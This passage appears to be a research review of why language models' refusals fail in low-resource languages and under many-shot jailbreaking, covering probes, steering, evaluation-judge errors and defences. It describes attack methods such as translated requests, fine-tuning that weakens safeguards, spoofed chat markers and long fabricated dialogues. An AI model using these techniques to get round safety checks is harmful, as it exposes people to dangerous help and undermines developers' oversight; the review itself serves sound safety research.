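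They infer two kinds of failure. In tier 3, the activations usually contain information about the harm, but the score along the refusal direction stays below the threshold. In tier 4, that information is often weak or missing. They found no case in which the refusal mechanism failed despite receiving a strong harm signal. A developer might correct a low score with a small adjustment, but a model that doesn't represent the harm has to learn more of the language first.

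The probes are weaker evidence than the AUC figures suggest. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. It may also pick up something other than harm. In one pair, the harmful request is about inciting violence and the harmless one is about encouraging peace, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing hostile words from friendly ones. Ifebi and colleagues also set the threshold at 0.95 without explaining why. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

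### Evidence from changing the activations

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested part of the account by intervening. Across 23 languages, three models with 7 to 9 billion weights refused 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 79% in medium-resource languages and 44% in low-resource ones.

Aziz and colleagues computed a single direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all the others. It separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including many where the models seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average, as in the example with a threshold of 3. Adding the direction to the activations restored much of the missing refusal, and the lower-resource groups needed a larger amount of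 it.

Adding such a direction can make a model refuse almost anything, as the yoga example shows, so the return of refusals proves little by itself. The amount that had to be added is the most informative part of this result, because the threshold rule also predicts that prompts with lower scores will need more, and they did.

The two studies disagree about Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues could still detect harmful requests in it, while the Minionese probes performed close to chance on two of the same models. One likely reason is that Aziz and colleagues used ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects as their harmless prompts, which are easier to tell from harmful requests than closely matched harmless ones are. They also measured at a middle layer, while the Minionese probes did worst in late layers. The claim in Aziz and colleagues' title that the failures are "not representation failures"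 is therefore too broad for the lowest-resource languages.

The main cause of failure also varies from model to model. In another test, Aziz and colleagues added the direction only when their classifier, working from the activations, labelled a prompt harmful. Among the harmful requests that Gemma 2 still didn't refuse, the classifier had missed 94%. For Llama 3.1, it had missed about half. For Qwen2.5, it had correctly labelled 68% as harmful, but the model didn't refuse them even with the direction added, so a low score can't fully explain that model's failures.

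All these models are small by current standards. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model with 30 billion weights, built for English and Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token through only a few of its many specialised parts, called experts.

In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). The harmfulness signal was at least 50% stronger in English. The change that produced a refusal came in the last layers and was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction. In those layers, the languages used different parts of the model. Each Indian language shared five to seven of the ten experts most closely linked to harm in English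 in the middle of the network, but at most two at the end.

Kompella and Mahajan then added the harmfulness direction in a middle layer at every step while the model wrote its reply. This turned 65% of the harmful replies they tested into refusals, along with 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random vector of the same size turned about 13% of the harmful replies into refusals. In this model, the language gap seems to arise mostly after the model has represented the harm.

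The result extends the explanation to a larger model of a different design, but only for languages such as Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, which have far more text online than Zulu or Guarani. A second model of similar size, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also complied with more harmful requests in the Indian languages (28%) than in English (7%), but Kompella and Mahajan did not try adding the harmfulness direction in that model. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on commercial models such as GPT-4o or Claude, because they don't have the weights.

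### Replies that are neither refusals nor help

The explanation also depends on how researchers label the replies. In Minionese, Ifebi and colleagues first removed replies that were very short, contained invalid characters or were in the wrong language. They then counted a reply as a success for the attacker unless their judge, a classifier named WildGuard, labelled it a refusal. A fluent reply on the wrong subject could therefore count as a success, so the high rates in tier 4 overstate how much help an attacker would get.

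Misunderstandings also complicate the explanation of why refusals fail. GPT-4 didn't refuse when it mistook a hacking script for a theatre script. Counting such replies as failures to refuse makes it look as though a safety mechanism broke down, when the model had simply misunderstood the question.

Labelling answers as non-harmful can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) examined a sample of non-harmful answers from four open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The models read a web page before answering and had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40% of the sampled answers were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model cited difficulty with the language or gave an unusable answer.

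The results from Aziz and colleagues show a similar problem. Qwen2.5 refused 44% of the harmful requests in Yoruba but also 40% of the harmless ones, so most of its refusals probably had little to do with harm.

### Pretraining or safety training

Both pretraining and safety training could be responsible for the language gap. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of the two in *The Language Barrier*.

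In the first experiment, GPT-4's replies to AdvBench requests were classed as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. Of the relevant replies, no more than 2% were harmful in any of nine high-resource languages, compared with 25% to 38% in nine low-resource languages. At least 98% of all replies addressed the request in the high-resource languages, compared with 65% to 82% in the low-resource ones.

Shen and colleagues then tested Llama 2, because they could compare it before and after safety training. They translated a set of English safety examples into the other languages, so that each language had the same amount, and trained the 7-billion-parameter model on all of them together. They also tested Meta's own chat version. The table shows the share of relevant replies that were harmful, averaged over five languages in each group.

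| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After training on translated example replies | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the model was about equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages. Safety training helped much more in the high-resource languages, even when every language had the same number of examples. Reinforcement learning undid some of the improvement. The model that predicted people's preferences was right 63% of the time in high-resource languages and 49% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

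Shen and colleagues suspect that the root cause is the shortage of low-resource text in pretraining, which leaves the model knowing too little of these languages to benefit from safety examples in them. Their direct test gave this idea little support. They applied the same safety training to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. The share of harmful responses was 2.4 points lower than for ordinary Llama 2 in both language groups, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points.

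Poor translation could also explain part of the result, since machine-translated refusals in Kamba, a Kenyan language, may have been bad training examples. Llama 2 also gave so many irrelevant replies in low-resource languages that these rates were calculated from a minority of its answers. Still, the experiment shows that training on equal numbers of translated examples does not always make a model equally safe in each language. Mismatched generalisation explains why models need safety training in more languages, but the benefit of that training seems to depend on how well a model already handles the language.

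### Learning a language can weaken refusals

Refusals can also weaken when a developer teaches a finished model a new language. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a small amount of harmless data in Newari, a low-resource language of Nepal, and in two languages they had invented. The models nevertheless became easier to jailbreak. When the data included translations between English and the new language, attacks succeeded more often and the harmful answers became more coherent. The researchers report a similar effect on GPT-4.

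Upadhayay and Behzadan conclude from the activations that the fine-tuned models prioritized writing correctly in the new language. The models switched to that language in the late layers, and this switch bypassed safeguards that worked mainly in English. Similarly, Kompella and Mahajan found that languages in Sarvam-30B diverged most near the output. The conclusion also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models deliberately fine-tuned to accept harmful requests still represented those requests as harmful.

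The new language may be only part of the cause. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attack success rates also rose after Llama 2 and Mistral models were fine-tuned on harmless data for mathematics, sentiment classification and programming. Many kinds of fine-tuning can make a model forget some of its safety training. Experiments with invented languages help show that the effect doesn't require harmful text in the new language. To measure what the language itself contributes, researchers would need to compare training in that language with the same amount of harmless training in English. Either way, a team that adapts an open model to an underserved language should test its refusals afterwards in both English and the new language.

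## How large the language gap is after allowing for measurement error

Models are usually said to be less safe in languages with less text online. Deng and colleagues reached that conclusion in 2023, and Lemofouet and colleagues describe later evidence for it as consistent. But a gap between English and, say, Swahili can have causes other than weaker refusals. The translation may have changed the request, the model may have misunderstood it, or the judge may be worse at reading Swahili. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a remaining gap for a small Llama model in six languages, but acknowledges that this kind of test cannot show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

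### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the reported rates must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, a flaw that enrolling more patients would not fix.

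Studies of language often break the first condition. *A Translational Note* compares its results for single languages with the 79% that Yong and colleagues found on GPT-4, and describes the drop as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the 79% was for four languages combined. Both studies tested Bengali, so GPT-4's 13% in that language would have been a closer comparison, although the models and requests would still differ.

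The judge that labels answers as harmful can make different errors in different languages, just as it can for different models. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in both English and Javanese. In English, the judge catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 10.4%. In Javanese, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 6%, so the measured rate is 13.4%. The three-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. If the judge instead caught 70% in Javanese and wrongly flagged 1%, the measured rate would be 7.9%, and the model would appear safer in Javanese than in English.

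### Separating the language from the request

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate some of these causes statistically. They sent MultiJail's 315 requests, in all ten of its languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most were the smaller and cheaper models in their families, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran nearly all the models at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. They collected ten answers per request in each language from each configuration, or about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged the answers on a scale from 5 for a clear refusal to 1 for full compliance. The researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe and treated incoherent or irrelevant answers as missing.

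They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty together, and can show whether a question became harder in translation for pupils of equal ability. Here each model configuration is a pupil, each harmful request is a question, and a safe answer is a correct one. The formula is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

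where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%.

| Term | Meaning | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | Model |
| δ | How much safer (or less safe) this model is in this language than in English | Model and language |
| β | How hard the request is to answer safely in English | Request |
| γ | Difficulty the language adds to every request for every model | Language |
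| τ | Extra difficulty this request has in this language | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If a request has α = 1, the model has θ = 2 and every other term is zero, the model answers safely with probability σ(2), or 88%. In a second language with γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.9, the sum in the brackets falls to 0.8 and the probability to 69%. The general difficulty of the language, γ, would have lowered the probability only to 85% by itself, so most of the drop comes from τ, which is specific to this request in this language. If the model also had a δ of 1.5 in that language, it would answer safely 91% of the time, more often than in English.

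The size of the drop also depends on α. Zhang and colleagues estimated an average α of about 2.7. At that value, the same model would answer the same request safely 99.6% of the time in English and 90% in the second language.

A formula with this many terms can explain the same data in several ways. If every request is harder in Thai, for instance, that could appear as one large γ or as hundreds of separate τ values. To limit this ambiguity, the researchers chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held τ close to zero for them. In tests on simulated data, this method worked well when as many requests became harder in translation as became easier. When half of all requests changed and all of those became harder, it picked worse reference points than random choice would have. The estimates of γ and τ are therefore least reliable if translation weakens refusals across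 a large share of requests, as the usual claim about low-resource languages might suggest.

The formula also does not show what causes a large τ. A bad translation, an unfamiliar cultural reference or a judge's mistake can each produce one.

### Models that were least safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the success rate was higher in English than in any of the other nine languages. This is the main surprise, and it doesn't depend on the formula. The table gives each family's range across all ten languages.

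| Family | Configurations | Attack success rate | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

The count of 22 overstates the independent evidence, since four settings of one model behave much alike. When Zhang and colleagues kept one setting per model, 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English. English also had the highest rate when all the models were pooled, but Grok accounts for much of that. GPT models often followed the older pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

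The difference was large in Grok. Attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. Half of its configurations used a reasoning mode, and these were much safer, with rates of 10.0% in English and 6.8% in Bengali, compared with 35.4% and 18.8% without reasoning. The gap in percentage points was therefore much smaller with reasoning, but English was still less safe than Bengali.

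Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, mattered less. The difference between a model's safest and least safe settings was only 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues write that more random settings consistently raised the success rate, but the safest Claude configuration used the second most random setting.

Randomness matters more when an attacker can try again. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 requests from two Llama 2 models, at each of 49 settings. The chance that a single reply was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance that at least one of the 49 was harmful rose steadily with randomness. At low temperatures, the models nearly always answered some requests and nearly always refused others. Higher temperatures made some of those refusals less certain.

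Repeating requests may also affect the language gap, because Zhang and colleagues found that low-resource languages had more requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on average in each of two languages. In one, the model always answers the same 10 requests out of 100 and always refuses the rest, so trying each request ten times still gets only 10 answered. In the other, every request has a 10% chance of being answered on each try, so ten tries get about 65 answered. The two languages look equally safe on average, but an attacker who can repeat requests would do far better in the second.

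Zhang and colleagues repeated the main test on part of XSafety, most of which comes from a Chinese benchmark. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. They take this as evidence that the reversal is not limited to MultiJail or to Grok. The totals match partly by coincidence, because eight GPT configurations joined the group and eight Grok configurations left it. A model's least safe language evidently depends on the requests as well as the model. The second test also used one answer per request instead of ten, so some of the changes may be noise.

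They have no explanation for the reversal. One possibility is that the requests were written in English and lose some force in translation, though they consider this unlikely, partly because of the result on XSafety. Another is that some developers aimed for a more permissive model and achieved this mainly in English, though people outside those companies can't easily check that.

### Misunderstood and mistranslated requests

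A safe answer in Javanese may only mean that the model didn't understand the request. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to identify answers in which Grok had failed to understand the language. These made up about 4% of the Javanese answers, 2% of the Swahili and under 1% of the Bengali. Excluding them changed the success rates by less than a percentage point, and the English rate stayed 6 to 10 points higher than the other three.

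The check counted any refusal, and any answer that engaged with the subject, as a sign of understanding, so it could catch only obvious failures. A vague answer from a model with weak Javanese would have passed. But the researchers also read 300 answers from configurations that were least safe in English. They found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, a difference that is hard to explain by poor comprehension.

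Other models misunderstand prompts much more often. *MSTS* (2025) tested MiniCPM 2.6, a small open model that processes images and text, in English and ten other languages. Outside English, 48% of its answers were safe only by accident, compared with 5% in English. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.0% in English to an average of 7.5% in the other languages, but the rate in Hindi was 36.5%, and the other nine averaged about 4%.

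A model can also look safe because it refuses almost everything. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had an attack success rate near zero but also refused many harmless requests in every language tested. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) found that Qwen2.5 refused too many harmless requests in all 11 non-English languages tested, while Llama 3.1 refused too few harmful ones outside English. Refusal rates alone are therefore a poor measure of safety, and *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) recommends examining unsafe answers separately.

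Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters found noticeable problems or worse in 11% of them, even though native speakers had translated the set. Most of the analysis relied on automatic quality scores, which agreed only weakly with the raters. Such weak agreement would tend to hide a real relationship, but the raters' own judgments predicted τ no better. No native speakers rated the Javanese or Swahili translations, where errors may be more common.

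A few bad translations still had large effects. An English request for instructions on hot-wiring a car became, in Bengali, a request for instructions on warming one up. Answers to this milder question should, if anything, have looked safer, but the judge marked 57% of them as unsafe. The same request has the highest τ values in the dataset, in seven languages. Zhang and colleagues report that theft has the highest average τ among the 100 largest values and suggest that models transfer physical concepts between languages less well than abstract ones. But this request accounts for at least 7 of the 18 theft entries. Without those seven, the average for theft would fall from 4.0 to about 2.1, close to the bottom of their list. That would remove the most striking example of the pattern, but some of the pattern would remain, because fraud, property crime and weapons still have somewhat higher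 averages than discrimination.

Some requests did not carry the same meaning even when translated accurately. Native speakers reviewed 30 requests that they had rated as perfectly translated but that still had extreme τ values. They thought 12 of these either involved something foreign to the language's speakers, such as a US Social Security number, or came across differently, for instance as less threatening.

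Translation quality may matter more in studies that rely on machine translation. Translation models sometimes soften harmful text or refuse to translate it. When Al Sahili and colleagues translated two sets of prompts and conversations with GPT-5 mini, 978 of 6,820 translations failed their checks and needed repair. If researchers silently drop such failures but keep the English originals, the translated set may lose some of the most harmful requests, which would make the other language look safer than it is.

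### Why conditioning on a safe English answer can mislead

A much larger survey of languages seems to support the usual claim. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It measured each model's bypass rate, which is the share of requests answered safely in English that the same model answered unsafely in translation. The models' average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

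Migone leaves out of the bypass rate any request that the model already answers harmfully in English, because translation has bypassed nothing in that case. But this also removes every case in which English was the less safe language. A bypass rate can't be negative, and it will be above zero even if the two languages are equally safe, as long as the model's answers vary.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering any given request unsafely, in either language, and each answer is independent of the others. The expected results for 100 requests are as follows.

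| | Safe in translation | Unsafe in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 49 | 21 |
| Unsafe in English | 21 | 9 |

Of the 70 requests with a safe English answer, 21 get an unsafe answer in translation, so the bypass rate is 30%. The language gap is zero, however, because sending the same 70 requests in English again would also produce 21 unsafe answers. If the model were unsafe 50% of the time in English and 30% in translation, the bypass rate would still be 30%, even though English would be less safe than translation.

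Real answers are not independent in this way, because some requests are easier to refuse than others in any language. This lowers the bypass rate expected by chance, but not to zero. Two more numbers would show how much translation adds: the share of requests with a safe translated answer that got an unsafe one in English, and the share that got an unsafe answer on a second try in English.

In Migone's study, the riskiest languages cluster in certain language families, and much the same families are risky for most models. Migone acknowledges that this shared ranking of families is confounded with degenerate translations, so some families may look risky because the translations into them are poor. The differences between models in this ranking remain significant after every control described in the abstract. This is evidence that models have different weak spots, but it doesn't establish that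 they are less safe in these languages than in English.

The bypass rates are also a poor way to rank models. Migone calculated them from the same answers using three conditioning schemes meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the scheme.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which appears to describe a previous version of the study, reports that the unsafe rate rose from English to low-resource languages by about 15 percentage points for one group of models and 20 to 25 for another. These figures are differences between two rates, so they would have been negative if the models had been safer in low-resource languages. They therefore suggest that a good part of the bypass rate reflects a real gap, at least as the company's judge and translations measured it. However, Welo Data supplies language data to AI developers and has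 a commercial interest in the finding. A conference announcement by Welo Data (2026) names Migone as its vice-president of research and innovation and calls for treating multilingual safety as core infrastructure.

### Where judges and human annotators disagree

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test by government AI institutes, in which people checked the answers. Singapore led the exercise, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The report calls the models A and B without disclosing which is which. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. When an annotator and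 the LLM judge disagreed, the annotator's label counted.

On average, 85.1% of model A's answers and 73.7% of model B's were acceptable. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but the gap was never more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. It also appeared in Mandarin and Japanese, which are not low-resource languages. The models had the most trouble with jailbreak attempts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them.

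An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so nonsense could count against the model, which it doesn't in most attack success rates. The annotators later added a "not applicable" label for some such answers. Part of the gap may still reflect weak language skills, and one of the two models officially supported only English.

The exercise also found cases where English was no safer. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for model A and about 14 points below for model B. In Cantonese, where the testers used only part of the prompts, answers were acceptable only in English about as often as they were acceptable only in Cantonese. A bypass rate calculated from those answers would be above zero even though the annotators found no overall gap.

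The automatic judge's labels differed from the annotators' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they differed on 5% or less. Swahili was one of these four, although it has much less text available than Japanese, so the amount of text in a language does not predict the judge's errors very well.

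The most common disagreement between the judge and the annotators was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge accepted because of the warning. One user asked whether a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this answer, but the annotator thought the detail amounted to encouragement. Reasonable people could disagree about this case. The Cantonese annotators raised a different problem, with a prompt about violating the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poems. They were judging answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where that copyright had expired, so the prompt no longer tested anything.

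Errors like the judge's reliance on warnings make a model look safer than it is. Nawal and colleagues found a similar bias in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Their judge scored 163 answers in the original and again in translation, and marked 47% of the originals as harmful but 57% of the translations. Its decision changed on 28% of the answers, mostly from safe to harmful. Translation can also introduce errors, so the second score isn't necessarily right. But a study that used only the original answers would probably have understated the harm in Igbo.

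The judge used by Zhang and colleagues did better. Two human evaluators agreed with its safe-or-unsafe labels on 93% and 97% of 300 answers. But there were only 30 answers per language, too few to measure agreement well in any single language. Both evaluators were also authors of the paper, and they relied on Google Translate for several languages. On a larger set, three LLM judges disagreed with one another more in Javanese (16%) than in English (10%). Switching the judge to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the success rate on one GPT-4o mini configuration from 6.6% to 9.7%, so a language gap of two or three points could easily come from the choice of judge.

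### The gap that remains

Some gaps are too large for these errors to explain, including the 50-point gap between English and Bengali that Atil and colleagues found on the smaller Llama 3.1 model. If the true rate in Bengali had matched the 1.7% in English, the judge would have had to flag about half of the harmless Bengali answers as harmful. Even the Igbo judge, the least consistent one here, changed its verdict on only 28% of answers. For small open models, then, the language gap is real and sometimes very large, although its exact size is uncertain.

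The language gap is much smaller for recent commercial models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models' safety scores on English prompts with their scores on a four-language version of the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, the maximum, on both. The other 12 scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language version. English makes up a quarter of that version's prompts, so the real difference between English and the other three languages is about a third larger, or 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the widest gap, about 0.16 after the same correction. Two DeepSeek models and GPT-4o scored slightly better on the four-language version than in English.

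These results leave out most of the world's languages. Zhang and colleagues tested no language with as little available text as Hmong or Guarani, and Migone tested 78 low-resource languages with a measure that cannot show a reversal. Both could be right if commercial models now refuse about as well in Swahili or Bengali as in English but much less well in languages with less text. Counting how often each model was unsafe in English but safe in translation in Migone's existing answers could help settle this without a new experiment.

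## Long prompts that weaken refusals

A harmful request in plain English can also get past a model's safety training if it comes at the end of a very long prompt. The best-known method is the many-shot attack, which exploits in-context learning. The attacker invents a long conversation in which an assistant answers many harmful questions, and the attacker then adds the real question at the end.

The attack usually needs dozens or hundreds of examples, so it became practical only when context windows grew. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that windows went from around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million over the course of 2023. At 250 tokens per example, the smaller window holds 16 examples and the larger one holds 40,000.

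### The first tests

Anil and colleagues, an Anthropic-led team, tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all now several generations old. About 128 examples in the prompt were enough to make every model give the undesirable answers to yes-or-no questions designed to reveal traits such as psychopathy. They tested Claude 2.0 on more serious requests, such as those for violent or deceptive content. Five examples had no effect, but 256 consistently led to harmful replies. The share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

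The examples did not have to come from the same category as the final request. When that request involved deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

The team also measured a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful reply, averaged over many requests. A lower loss means the model finds the harmful reply more likely. The loss can reveal a change even when harmful replies are still too rare to show up in a sample. It followed a power law:

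loss = C·n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of examples. C sets the height of the curve, since the loss with one example is C + K. The exponent a sets how quickly the loss falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is the floor that the loss approaches. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and C determines the line's height while a determines its slope.

Suppose C is 8, a is 0.5 and K is 0. With one example the loss is 8, which gives a probability of e^(−8), or 0.03%. With 64 examples the loss is 8/√64 = 1, and the probability is 37%. With 256 examples the probability is 61%. These values are only illustrative. The measured losses were often in the hundreds because any exact long reply is very improbable, so a loss does not translate directly into an attack success rate.

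Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions. They took this as evidence that the attack relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a defence that blocks the attack might also make the model worse at learning from harmless examples.

### Why ordinary safety training was not enough

The team tracked how the power law changed during safety training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning. The training made harmful replies less likely at the start of the curve, but the slope stayed about as steep, so each additional example still helped the attacker as much as before.

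The table continues the illustration, with K at zero throughout. One kind of training doubles C and the other lowers a.

| Examples | Before training (C = 8, a = 0.5) | Higher start (C = 16, a = 0.5) | Flatter slope (C = 8, a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |

In a test with a short prompt, the model with the higher start looks far safer than the other two, but an attacker can bring it back to 37% by using 256 examples instead of 64. Reaching 37% on the model with the flatter slope would take about a billion examples.

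Training on the attack itself had the same limitation. Anil and colleagues trained models to give harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples, then tested them with up to 30. The training raised the curve's starting point but left its slope about the same. They acknowledge that a higher starting point might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but adding another jailbreak to the prompt can lower it again.

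Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different formula. They treat the examples as evidence about which pattern the model should continue. In a simplified version with two patterns, refusing and complying,

odds of complying after n examples = starting odds × r^n

where r is how strongly each example favours complying. If r is 2 and the starting odds are one in a million, the odds are about even after 20 examples. If training cuts the starting odds a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker needs only ten more.

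They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. The training lowered the starting odds of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the model still behaved harmfully. This result doesn't establish that models weigh evidence in this way. Across seven models, the formula fitted the data about as well as the power law, with average errors of 0.163 and 0.168 respectively.

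Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, kept the final request the same and increased the number of harmful examples from one to 16. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to that of harmless ones. Under the threshold rule described earlier, each example seems to push the request a little further below the score needed for a refusal.

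Chen and colleagues argue that the examples in the prompt act like a temporary round of fine-tuning on harmful data. Their derivation is an approximation that holds for small changes, so they overstate the result when they call the two processes equivalent. Their measurements also compare harmful with harmless prompts, so they may not separate the model's recognition of harm from its tendency to refuse.

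### Defences that flatten the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B and flattened it. Panickssery also worked on the original study.

One defence was to clean the input. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's, and an attacker can copy these markers to make an invented conversation look real. A company that runs the model can strip them from the input, which forces the attacker to make up other labels. A second defence was to fine-tune the model on about 4,000 examples, which included many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply, ordinary conversations and some number puzzles. Half of the attacks used made-up labels, so the model also learned to resist attacks that had already been cleaned.

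The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified as inappropriate when the attack used the most examples the tests allowed. That limit was 28 examples for the third set of questions and 48 for the others.

| Test | No defence | Cleaned input | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
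| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insulting the user | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Cleaning was enough for the harmful questions but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that cleaning worked partly because this small model could not understand unfamiliar labels. A stronger model might understand them better and so be less protected by cleaning. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the labels, if anything, made the attack more effective on Claude 2.0.

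After the fine-tuning, the model learned from harmless examples as well as before in a task where it had to label the digits in a string as odd or even. That task is a narrow test of in-context learning, though, and somewhat resembles the number puzzles in the training data. The model refused fewer harmless requests, and its score on a standard conversation test fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73. But in long everyday conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the original model's reply better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%, apparently because the new replies explained less and used fewer lists.

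Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the attacks with made-up labels in their training data. The length of the training attacks may also have mattered, because they never tested their model on an attack longer than the longest it had trained on. They trained on attacks with up to 65 examples and tested on attacks with no more than 48, while Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30.

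Their longest prompts were 8,192 tokens, which they give as the model's context window, but Llama 3.1 can read 128,000. They project that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on the first set of questions at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times what the model can read, but it is a quarter of the actual window. The result shows that training can flatten the curve for short attacks, but not that the fine-tuned model is safe against prompts that fill its context window.

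A developer can also add text to the prompt, and its placement seems to matter a great deal. When Anil and colleagues put examples of refusals before a 205-example attack, the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. When they put warnings both before and after the attack, the rate fell to 2%, but they did not measure how the warnings affected the model's usefulness.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of position directly by adding one example of a refusal at different points in attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The attack succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests without the example, 58% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Refusals of harmless requests rose by less than half a percentage point on this model, and its average score on ordinary tasks fell from 33.9 to 33.6. These are very good results for one added example, but the attacks all came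 from earlier work, and an attacker who knew about the defence might find a way around it.

Separate classifiers may struggle with long inputs too, and *LongGuard* (2026) found that they detect much less of the unsafe content as inputs grow.

### Number of examples or total length

Adding examples also makes a prompt longer, so the original results could not fully separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of length. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that length matters more.

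| Change to the prompt | If the examples matter most | If length matters most |
|---|---|---|
| More examples, same length | Attack gets stronger | Little change |
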